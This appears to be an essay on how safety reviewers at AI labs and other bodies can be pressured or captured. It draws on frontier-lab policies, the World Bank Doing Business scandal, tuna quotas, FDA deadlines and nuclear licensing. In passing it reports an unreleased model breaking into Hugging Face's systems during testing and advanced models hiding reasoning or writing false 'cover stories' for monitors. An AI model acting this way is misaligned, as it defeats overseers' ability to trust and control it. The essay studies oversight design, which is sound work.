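Anthropic gives its board a role in certain decisions under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, which covers risk reports and outside reviews of them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* analyzes the version that introduced this system. It says that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve decisions that rest partly on the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already create (its "marginal risk"). The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company set up the trust to elect a majority of the board, although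 the board chose the first trustees. GovAI presents the approval requirement as an exception, which suggests that management makes most release decisions.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decisions jointly with the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. He had the expertise, but he also had as much reason as anyone to want Anthropic's research to succeed.

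Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, assigns review of the company's most dangerous models to internal governance bodies. Senior staff lead these bodies. In 2025, co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, and the chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The framework does not specify who appoints their members or whether the chief executive can overrule them.

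None of the three companies has published a rule that lets its technical reviewers stop a release against the chief executive's wishes. At OpenAI and Anthropic, any formal check on the chief executive comes from the board or the trust, whose members are less directly involved in the tests.

### Less time to test

The clearest accounts of schedule pressure come from anonymous sources. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed catastrophic-risk tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. One source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

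In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people, reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to test its models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

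OpenAI's reply could be right about automated tests, which can cover in hours what once took weeks. It is less convincing for abilities that people find only by working with a model for a long time. The two reports came nine months apart and concerned different models, so one unusually rushed week is unlikely to explain both. They show that OpenAI's reviewers had less chance of noticing a model that failed the company's standard, but they don't show that OpenAI released one.

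David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned from the company in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's method of releasing models and then fixing problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

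Robinson was unusually well placed to know, but he mainly criticizes a culture, and his criticism would apply even if management had accepted all of its reviewers' recommendations. If everyone at a lab believes that the next version can fix whatever goes wrong, nobody needs to pressure the safety staff.

A few weeks earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). Both resignations are documented, but whether the companies are reckless is a judgement. People with a similar view of the risk can also act on it differently, as when Christiano joined OpenAI's board in the same week that Coxon left Anthropic.

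### What the staff fear

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November 2026, is the broadest account of staff concerns and draws on interviews with more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would put profits before safety.

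OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. The sources fear what executives might do, which is not evidence that executives have already overruled a safety body.

Some staff were also debating whether to reserve the strongest models for use inside the company. A safety body that could only stop releases would then have little to do. Anthropic pointed out to Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI's policy partly covers internal use. It applies to internal AI agents that are much more capable than earlier ones, and it requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous models. A joint lab's safety authority would need similar powers over internal use and development from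 the start, especially if member states planned to use the lab's models for their own purposes before release.

### Rules that change when they start to bind

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In October 2024 the company added in a footnote that it might lower those safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent measures. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. Under the new system, GovAI explains, Anthropic can signal in a risk report that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high and still decide to proceed.

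This argument has some force, because a pause by one company doesn't stop the rest. But it applies most strongly when competition is fierce, which is also when a commitment to pause is most likely to matter. OpenAI's policy also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that the company says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor.

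Anthropic changed its policy publicly and gave reasons, rather than secretly instructing reviewers. But the change suggests that a safety standard offers little protection if the people it restrains can rewrite it. In a joint lab, management should be able to propose changes to the standard but not adopt them.

OpenAI's policy said the company expected to update its rules before any model reached "critical", the highest level in its system. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced the update only in August 2026, after concluding that its forthcoming model Astra might already have reached that level in cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing.

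OpenAI did, however, pause work on Astra, put its largest training run on hold and suspend about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that the company also delayed a model release over safety concerns. These pauses count against the idea that a commercial lab will always press ahead. But they followed a serious security breach, and management could both start and end them, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if the reviewers wanted to stop and management did not.

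### Five days in November 2023

The most famous use of formal power over an AI company's management was the dismissal of a chief executive, rather than a decision about a model. In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and investors had no vote on it. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no public examples.

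Legally, the dismissal should have settled the matter. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, said over the weekend that it would hire Altman, and the staff soon understood that it would hire them too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Many employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued the company at around $86 billion. By late Tuesday, OpenAI had announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

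The directors gave way, without losing a vote or a court case, because their opponents could move almost everything of value to Microsoft within weeks and leave them in control of a company with hardly any staff.

It is less clear that this was a defeat for safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chair responded by citing the review. If Toner is right, the breakdown of trust was partly about safety, because a board needs accurate information from the chief executive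 to oversee safety.

Delaying one release would provoke far less anger than dismissing a popular chief executive, so a safety authority need not fear a staff walkout every time it orders a delay. A walkout would become a danger if the authority ordered a stop that threatened the whole programme. The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little, because employees had no reason to side with a board whose evidence they had not seen. A safety authority would therefore benefit from sharing as much of its reasoning with the lab's staff as security allows.

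### What do the reviewers actually see?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group bases its decisions mainly on two documents. A Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests and notes on how to interpret them. A Safeguards Report describes the possible routes to severe harm, the protections against each, and the risk that remains. The group can ask for deeper tests or an outside opinion, but if a summary leaves out a strange result that an evaluator took for a software fault, the group will probably never ask about it.

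Much therefore depends on who writes the reports. The first version of OpenAI's policy gave that job to a dedicated Preparedness team, which ran the tests and reported to the group. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved that team and moved its work to other teams. This might put evaluators closer to the people whose models they judge, but it might also give them better access to those models. The reorganisation alone does not show which effect is stronger.

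The group's members are insiders too. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the group's chair in 2025, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at OpenAI for five years. Long experience helps a reviewer spot a weak test, but it can also make colleagues' assumptions seem obviously true.

The Hugging Face breach shows how evidence can be missing without anyone hiding it. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Reviewers therefore had no monitoring data to check for warnings. OpenAI has since made new monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning. The system checks all text the model produces, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and requires roughly 20% extra computing. This is expensive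 on a large training run, so a director under pressure would have an obvious reason to ask whether every run needs it.

The models may also mislead their evaluators. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, even honest evaluators could send the reviewers bad evidence.

Bringing in outsiders is the most direct remedy the companies have tried. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for talking to employees, resolving disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results. This is better than sending outsiders a finished summary. But the assessors are there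 at OpenAI's invitation, and those who hope for a second phase have some reason to soften their criticism. A joint lab could remove that incentive by letting the safety authority choose and pay the assessors.

### How would a state-owned lab differ?

A lab that governments own outright would have no share price to protect and no employees waiting to sell stock. Forethought's plan is an exception because it includes private investors and a commercial contractor. If the lab also had a legal monopoly, staff who objected to a stop could not take the same work to a rival, so a walkout like the one in 2023 would be a much weaker threat. Without a monopoly, the lab would compete for researchers with companies that can pay them in shares, and its director could argue that every long pause would drive researchers away.

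Political deadlines could take the place of commercial ones. A minister might promise a model before an election, or a group of leaders might want something to announce at a summit. These dates can be harder to move than a product launch, because a company can often delay a launch before outsiders know the date, whereas a government that misses a public promise has to explain itself to voters and opponents. Shareholders also have some interest in caution, because a disaster would reduce the value of their shares for years, but a minister who expects to leave office soon may care more about the announcement than about what happens afterwards.

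Governments could also do what Microsoft did in 2023. A large contributor that disliked a stop could offer the researchers places in a national programme, which might leave the council in charge of a lab with no researchers. Long-term funding would not prevent this, but the members could agree in the founding treaty not to recruit the lab's staff during a dispute over safety.

Outsiders would also probably learn less about pressure inside a lab like MAGIC. Most of what the public knows about such pressure at AI companies comes from people who resigned or spoke to journalists, and far fewer people would speak out if breaking a non-disclosure agreement could mean prison.

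## What happens when member states work through management?

The director of a joint AI lab would depend on member states for money, so a government that wanted a particular safety decision might not need to speak to the safety authority. It could complain to the director, who could then press the technical staff. The best-documented example of governments working through management in this way comes from the World Bank, which lends to governments for development and belongs to its member states.

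From 2004, the Bank published *Doing Business*, a yearly report that came to rank about 190 countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared a great deal about their rank. The Bank had also cited the report in connection with $15.5 billion of its own lending, according to a review by outside economists (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021).

In 2017 and 2019, World Bank staff improperly changed the Doing Business data for four countries. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out why. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), drew on about 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

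### How China stayed in 78th place

In 2017 the World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, were running a campaign to raise more capital from its members. The Bank feared that at least one important member would reduce its commitment, and China was among several that worried about how the Bank would recalculate ownership shares. Georgieva told the lawyers that the Bank was in "very deep trouble" if the campaign missed its goals.

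China had ranked 78th in the previous edition, and its officials thought the rank did not reflect their reforms. They complained to Kim and others from May 2017, and more often as publication approached. In September, China's representative on the Bank's board told staff that everyone would be relieved if the rank improved. On 14 October a senior Chinese official had dinner with Georgieva and stressed that she was the person responsible for making sure the report reflected China's reforms.

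Kim's staff had meanwhile begun asking how China was doing. When they heard in September that its result would be worse, one aide wrote to another, "I think I'm going to cry." On 16 October the *Doing Business* team approved the final report for printing, with China in 85th place. The next day Kim's chief of staff met the team's leaders to discuss how to raise China's rank, and the Bank considered several options over the next three days.

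| Option | Effect on the ranking | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | China would rise to 70th | Georgieva rejected it for political reasons |
| Add Macao's data as well | Unknown | The team collected no data on Macao |
| Use the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of an average | China would rise, but so would similar countries | The senior director in charge advised against it |
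| Publish the real result with an explanation | China would fall to 85th | The same director recommended it, without success |
| Give China more credit on three data points | China would stay at 78th | The Bank published this version |

Machen and colleagues found that Georgieva took over the issue on 18 October and brought in her adviser Simeon Djankov, one of the founders of the report. Djankov and a few of the team's leaders then looked for answers they could defend changing without affecting other countries' scores. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect and no other country had the same law, so the team could give China more credit for it without changing any other country's score.

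The three changes raised China's score from 64.5 to 65.3, according to the corrected figures in Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business*, and moved the country up seven places. Djankov emailed the team, "Excellent work. Please go ahead with report publication." He later said he had no role in revising the report, but the lawyers had his emails and building records that contradicted his claim to have been mostly in London.

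The options that changed a general rule also helped other countries or had side effects that outsiders might have noticed, while the one that worked affected only China. An AI lab's reviewers should therefore be most suspicious of a late correction that changes the result for a single model, especially if that model is close to the threshold.

### Did China ask for this?

Machen and colleagues describe Chinese officials complaining and expressing hopes, but did not find that China asked anyone to alter data. They say that their report does not imply any improper conduct by Chinese or other officials, who often had a legitimate interest in their rankings. This does not fully clear those officials, because the Bank had asked the lawyers to examine its own internal circumstances rather than the conduct of governments. The Bank also initiated one of the contacts. With Georgieva's approval, two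 Bank officials asked China's representative how his country would react to a lower rank, and he replied that it would not be pleased.

Much of the rest depended on what Bank staff thought their superiors wanted. Kim said he told China what he told every unhappy government, that the method might need updating but that reforms were the way to a better rank. The lawyers found no proof that he ordered illegitimate changes. He suggested that his aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for a wish to improve it, though he also thought they were unlikely to have acted on their own. The lawyers concluded that, whatever Kim intended, his aides probably acted to produce the result they believed he wanted.

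This is anticipatory compliance, in which people carry out a wish that nobody has clearly expressed. It may have happened at two levels. If the lawyers are right about the motive, the Bank's leaders wanted to keep China happy during the capital negotiations, and Kim's aides wanted to keep Kim happy.

There is even less evidence of state pressure behind the Saudi changes. Saudi officials had complained to Kim about their result in September 2018. A year later, a draft list of the most improved countries put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director at the Bank, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. He sent an employee to Jordan to check its reforms, and when the data proved correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead.

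Djankov said the idea came from two senior Bank officials responsible for the Middle East, who denied it. The lawyers found no evidence that the president's office or the board took part. They thought the aim was probably to reward Saudi Arabia, which was paying the Bank for advice, partly on matters the report scored. Djankov had given a speech in Saudi Arabia predicting that this advice would improve the country's results.

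In the same edition, Djankov lowered Azerbaijan's score by refusing to count three reforms that his team had credited, because he suspected its government of influencing the people who supplied the data. The Bank later reversed his decision, and Azerbaijan moved from 34th to 28th. The lawyers don't mention any government that wanted Azerbaijan marked down. A manager with this much control over technical staff can evidently refuse credit unfairly as well as grant it unfairly, and in an AI lab such a refusal would be a false stop.

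On this evidence, it is hard to say that China or Saudi Arabia captured the report, because capture requires deliberate action by the party concerned, and lobbying for a better rank is not the same as asking for false data. The evidence more strongly suggests that the Bank's managers captured it, partly because the members had money to give. A rule against taking instructions from governments would not have helped much, since the lawyers found none.

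Other governments may have been less restrained. Alfaro and colleagues mention reports that some had pressed Bank staff, or the local experts who answered its questionnaires, to manipulate scores. After the scandal, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank's sister institution, reviewed its own safeguards. Its *Review of Institutional Safeguards* (2022) warns that governments may press the IMF's managing director to influence staff analysis, because the same person heads the staff and chairs the board. In a survey for the review, 18% of IMF staff said that someone, not necessarily a government, had unduly influenced their work. The review also notes that staff who merely expect pressure may censor themselves, in which case an investigator would find no evidence of pressure.

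### Georgieva's denial

Georgieva had become the IMF's managing director by the time the lawyers reported in September 2021. In a statement published by the IMF (2021), she said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her. Bloomberg's *Georgieva Gives IMF Board Detailed Defense on World Bank Probe* (2021) describes a letter in which she denied pressing staff to inflate China's rank because of the capital increase. She wrote that she had asked the team to check every data point thoroughly, and had learned only later that the team had changed some of China's data.

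Shanta Devarajan, the senior director who had recommended publishing the real result, defended Georgieva. Rappler reported him saying that he had never felt any pressure, that she had told the team not to compromise the report's integrity, and that the lawyers had used only half of what he told them. According to the lawyers, however, he acknowledged in his interview that the team's leaders had pushed the data in a certain direction for geopolitical reasons, and recalled Georgieva thanking him for doing his "bit for multilateralism". The lawyers also report that she went to a manager's home the weekend before publication to collect a copy of the report. She told them she had never visited that employee's home before or since, and could not recall why she had not had the report delivered to her office.

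The IMF's board discussed the matter at eight meetings, a much more careful process than the one that removed José Bustani from the OPCW. In October 2021 it concluded that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that Georgieva had played an improper role, and that it had full confidence in her, according to the text reproduced in Taktakishvili (2021), *Statement By The IMF On Its Review On The Investigation*. The U.S. Treasury's *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen’s Call with IMF Managing Director* (2021) also found no basis for a change of leadership without further direct evidence, though it said the lawyers had raised legitimate concerns.

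The board's conclusion leaves Georgieva's role unproved, but it does not cast doubt on the data changes, which the Bank had corrected the year before, or show that staff felt free to refuse to make them. The World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), reports that nine of the 15 team members interviewed said they had been pressured, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data. Eight of the nine said they had done so.

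Georgieva's instruction could have biased the results even if her defence is true. Devarajan remembered the instruction as a request to verify China's numbers and make sure that China got credit for its reforms. A team that rechecks one disappointed country's results for missed credit will probably find some, because many of the scores involve judgement. It would find just as much in other countries' results if it looked. The director of an AI lab could bias the safety authority in the same way by asking it to recheck every failed test but never a pass.

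### Why did it take so long to come out?

The team had no independent superior to turn to. Georgieva oversaw the department that produced the report, and she and Kim were also responsible for raising the capital. Employees told the lawyers that they could not challenge an order from the president or the chief executive without risking their jobs.

Fear of retaliation made this worse. Staff said that Djankov offered promotions to those who complied and punished those who questioned him. He had also told a team meeting that he had connections in the Bank's ethics office and would find out if anyone complained. Short-term consultants were especially vulnerable, because some would have lost the right to stay in the United States if the Bank had not renewed their contracts.

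The formal checks depended on the same frightened people. Three reviewers within the team were supposed to approve each data point, and five of the nine improper changes passed all three. The auditors also found that, of the 112 changes the team had made to three editions after circulating drafts within the Bank, only nine lacked a properly documented reason, and these were the nine that staff later reported. A rule requiring written reasons would therefore have flagged the improper changes, at least until managers learned to supply plausible reasons.

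Outsiders could not check the results either, because the Bank did not publish the individual answers behind the scores. Alfaro and colleagues recommended publishing anonymized answers so that anyone could reproduce the report's results. Researchers might then have noticed that China's score no longer matched its answers, although a disputed reading of a law would have been harder to catch than a wrong number.

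An AI lab often couldn't publish dangerous test results, but it could deposit the first version where management can't alter it. The IMF similarly limits changes to staff reports once they have gone to its board. Locking the rankings in this way on 16 October 2017 would have blocked the changes to China's data. It would also have given Kim's aides a reason to seek changes earlier, so Machen and colleagues suggest keeping rankings within the team until they are final. Keeping test results from the director of an AI lab would be risky, because the director may need to tighten security as soon as a test goes badly.

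The staff eventually exposed the changes themselves. Paul Romer, a former chief economist of the Bank and a critic of the rankings, dates Djankov's departure to April 2020 in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*. That same month, the acting chief economist responded to anonymous comments in a staff survey by asking the team to report any pressure, past or present. In June, 32 months after the changes to China's data, the eight employees who admitted changing data came forward.

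The World Bank paused the report in August 2020 and ended it on 16 September 2021, the day it released the lawyers' findings (World Bank 2021). Alfaro and colleagues had proposed the milder remedy of keeping the data and dropping the rankings, because they thought rankings invited interference. A safety authority can't stop its assessments or publish data without a verdict, since someone has to decide whether a model passes.

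### A hypothetical AI lab

In a hypothetical case, a joint AI lab is negotiating its next five years of funding, and country A has offered a quarter of the money but not signed. A model built for the lab by A's leading AI company is waiting for clearance. In the first round of tests, it scores just above the lab's threshold for help with cyberattacks, which would mean four months of extra security work. Over dinner, A's delegate truthfully tells the director that A's parliament votes on the money in six weeks and that bad news would be unfortunate, but does not ask for anything.

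The next morning the director asks the head of testing whether the result is solid. A new scoring method would also change other models' results, so the testers look for a narrower change. In three of the simulated attacks, the model succeeded only after an evaluator gave it a hint, and the graders had disagreed about whether to count these as successes. The testers now count them as failures, and the score falls just below the threshold. The safety authority receives the revised score and clears the model. Its approval is captured assent, even though nobody from A has contacted the authority and the director can truthfully say they asked only for a check.

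Making A's delegate abstain would achieve nothing here, because the council never votes. A register of contacts might record the dinner, but not what the director concluded from it. The Challenger case suggests that the authority would have a better chance of catching the problem if it had received the first score directly. It could also require the testers to apply any new grading rule to earlier models that took the same test. If similar hints contributed to country B's model failing last year, B's delegate will want to know why results obtained with hints counted then.

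The lab could also put someone with no power over the testers in charge of fundraising. This would help only partly, because the director would still know that the lab might run out of money. And the director could please A just as easily by ordering another round of tests on B's next model, which would look like diligence.

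## What if every member wants faster approvals?

In the hypothetical case of country A's cyberattack model, B's delegate was the person most likely to reopen the matter, because B's own model had failed the same test. Much of the protection that governments could give a safety authority is accidental in this way, since they watch one another for selfish reasons. The blocking votes that four founders would hold under Forethought's plan would likewise protect the authority only while four founders wanted to block.

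Suppose a rival AI programme outside the lab makes a sudden advance. A and B are now both worried about it, and B's delegate no longer asks why A's score changed, because B would like the same treatment for its own model. The director usually wants models cleared anyway, so has no reason to resist.

### How often would they all press at once?

The effect on the safety authority depends on whether members press for approval for separate reasons or for a shared one. Suppose a lab has seven members and each presses for approval in 30% of reviews. If they act independently, the chance that at least five press at once is 21 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7 + 0.3⁷, or about 3%. (There are 21 ways to choose five members out of seven, and 7 ways to choose six.) In nearly every review, at least three governments would not be pressing the authority to approve.

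Now suppose that a quarter of reviews take place just after a rival's advance, and that each member presses with a probability of 90% in those reviews and 10% in the others. The average is still 30%, because 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. But at least five members press in 97% of the reviews that follow an advance and in almost none of the others, or about 24% of all reviews.

| | Members act independently | A rival's advance moves them together |
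|---|---|---|
| At least five of seven press | 3% | 24% |
| All seven press | 0.02% | 12% |
| At least 15 of 21 press | 0.01% | 25% |

Tripling the membership makes joint pressure very rare in the first column but has no effect in the second. A good record between a rival's advances wouldn't be reassuring either. Five or more members would press together in about one review in 5,700 during those periods, so the council might seem safely divided until the first alarming advance. Actual governments would probably fall somewhere between the two columns, and a few might respond to a rival's advance by asking for more caution.

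### Bluefin tuna

The member governments of the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) set catch limits with advice from the commission's own scientists. Members have a reason to want high limits, because another country may catch any fish that their own fleets leave in the sea.

The recovery plan that ICCAT (2006) adopted for eastern bluefin tuna allowed a catch of 29,500 tonnes in 2007 and 28,500 in 2008. Scientists had recommended a maximum of 15,000, according to Greenpeace's *Game over*. In November 2008 the commission set a limit of 22,000 tonnes for 2009, although its scientists had advised between 8,500 and 15,000 and warned that the fishery might otherwise collapse. The Independent's *Is this the end of the bluefin tuna?* reports that the European Union drove the decision. The members were not quite unanimous, since the United States had argued for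 15,000 tonnes in 2006.

The governments simply set a higher catch limit than the scientists advised, so nobody needed to corrupt the scientists. Because the advice was public, the gap was easy to see. ENN's *Collapsing fishery gets tuna commission a blast from own review* reports that a review panel appointed by the commission itself concluded that the world "deserves better performance from ICCAT".

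In November 2009 the commission cut the limit to 13,500 tonnes, about half the amount originally planned for 2010, according to Pew Environment Group (2009). Pew Charitable Trusts' *Independent Review Calls for Improved Management of Atlantic Tunas and Sharks* (2016) describes a second review that found better management, particularly of eastern bluefin. Bluefin numbers rose, and then the members returned to high limits. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Backsliding by ICCAT Jeopardizes Future of Atlantic Fisheries* (2017) reports a yearly limit of 2,350 tonnes for the smaller western stock, although scientists had said the limit had to be 1,000 tonnes or less for the stock to keep growing.

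Pew and Greenpeace campaign for stricter limits, so their language may be too strong, but the gap between the advice and the quota doesn't depend on how they describe it. Public criticism may have helped bring about the 2009 cut, although fear of losing the fishery could have mattered more. In either case, the members had time to correct themselves because a tuna stock can recover. A lab that had published the weights of a dangerous model could not take them back three years later.

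### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Pressure for speed can also affect the experts' own work. The most closely studied example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. In 1992 Congress allowed it to collect fees from drug companies, and in return the FDA promised to decide on applications by set dates. The usual deadline was twelve months at first and ten after 1997. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes a bargain between the agency, Congress and interest groups, in which both drug companies and patients' advocates expected to gain.

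Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American label. The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted to omitting four or five warnings but replied that the FDA's own records had gaps too. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs had serious problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others, up from 14% and 3% originally, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few can change the comparison a good deal.

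The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and found a similar result. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high, though the second estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 32. The deadlines clearly changed the timing of decisions, since approvals peaked in the twelfth month under a twelve-month deadline and in the tenth month under a ten-month deadline. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers in a hurry consult outside advisers less and rush the wording of the label. They found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs.

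*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) found no link between review timing and later safety problems. It used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs, of which 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings by July 2016. Co-author Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, so the paper did not come from a neutral party. But its sample starts with drugs submitted in late 1997, after the first five years of deadlines, and both sides could be right if the FDA had learned to work faster by then. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a recent review of the research, describes the deadline result as suggesting "a potential link".

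Reviewers may rush even when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 15% of American approvals and 21% of those in a combined sample from Europe and Asia fell in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also surged before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved during these surges later had more reports of harm, especially in years when regulators had approved few drugs before December. Reports of harm are a rough measure, partly because popular drugs attract more of them, but the December surge is hard to explain by lobbying or by the drugs themselves.

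Cohen and colleagues also argue that reviewers in a hurry lean toward approval because everyone can count approvals straight away, whereas harm may take years to appear. An AI lab's council would create the same incentive if it published the number of models cleared each year, even if no member called the authority.

### The American nuclear regulator since 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, now faces open and fairly united pressure to work faster. Congress asked for quicker procedures in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and the president issued Executive Order 14300 in 2025. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, agrees that growing demand for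 electricity requires faster licensing but also defends the agency's autonomy.

The rules have changed quickly. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In October it finalised a rule that lets companies use data from government test reactors in their applications, provided they identify any differences that could affect safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls this the first major change to reactor rules completed under the order.

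A week later, the NRC set deadlines for contested hearings, in which opponents challenge an application. These hearings often took years. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), most should now take about a year and the simplest about six months. Hearings will also begin before the NRC's staff have finished their technical review. This saves months, but opponents may have to argue before they have seen the complete analysis.

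In November the NRC narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts. The committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" designs, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its chair supported the change. There is a sensible argument for not using scarce experts on familiar designs. But Carpenter and colleagues think the FDA also cut back on outside advice under its deadlines, and somebody has to decide in advance which designs are familiar.

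The NRC says that its safety standards have not changed, and it is far too early to tell from accident records whether faster reviews are worse. The faster reviews are not good evidence of capture either, because elected politicians asked for them in public and the agency made the changes through published rules, one of which drew 136 comments. If an AI lab's members want faster approvals, the lab should hope they are as open about it.

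### The case for speed

People can also die because approvals are slow. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an opinion article on medical research, cites the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of a law that required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Peltzman found that the law greatly delayed new drugs without measurably improving safety. Cohen and colleagues accept that rushed reviews might do good overall if regulators are normally too cautious. The argument for faster approval is strongest for dying patients, who may reasonably prefer a risky drug to none. It is weaker for AI because most of the people a dangerous model could harm would have had no say in the risk.

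AI adds another reason for speed, because a less careful developer may release its model first if the lab delays. Suppose that releasing the lab's model today carries a 4% risk of disaster, and that four months of extra work would reduce this to 1%. The rival's model would carry a 10% risk. If the delay gives the rival a probability q of releasing first, and only the first model released matters, then the risk from waiting is (1 − q) × 1% + q × 10%. Waiting is safer if q is below one third. If the rival is close enough to release that q is above one third, members who press for approval could be right, even though the model falls short of the standard.

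However, the calculation favouring speed rests on the assumption that the rival's model stops being dangerous once it comes second. If the rival would release it anyway, the lab's haste adds a risk instead of replacing one. The case for hurrying is stronger if the lab could use its lead to build defences or persuade the rival to slow down than if it would gain only publicity.

### Who should make that choice?

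The safety authority can estimate the 4% and the 1%, at least roughly. It has no special knowledge of q, which depends on a rival's secrets and intentions, and it has no mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear to win a race. Those are political questions, which the council may lawfully answer if the lab's treaty lets it overturn a stop. If the treaty doesn't address this, the stop should stand until the members change the treaty.

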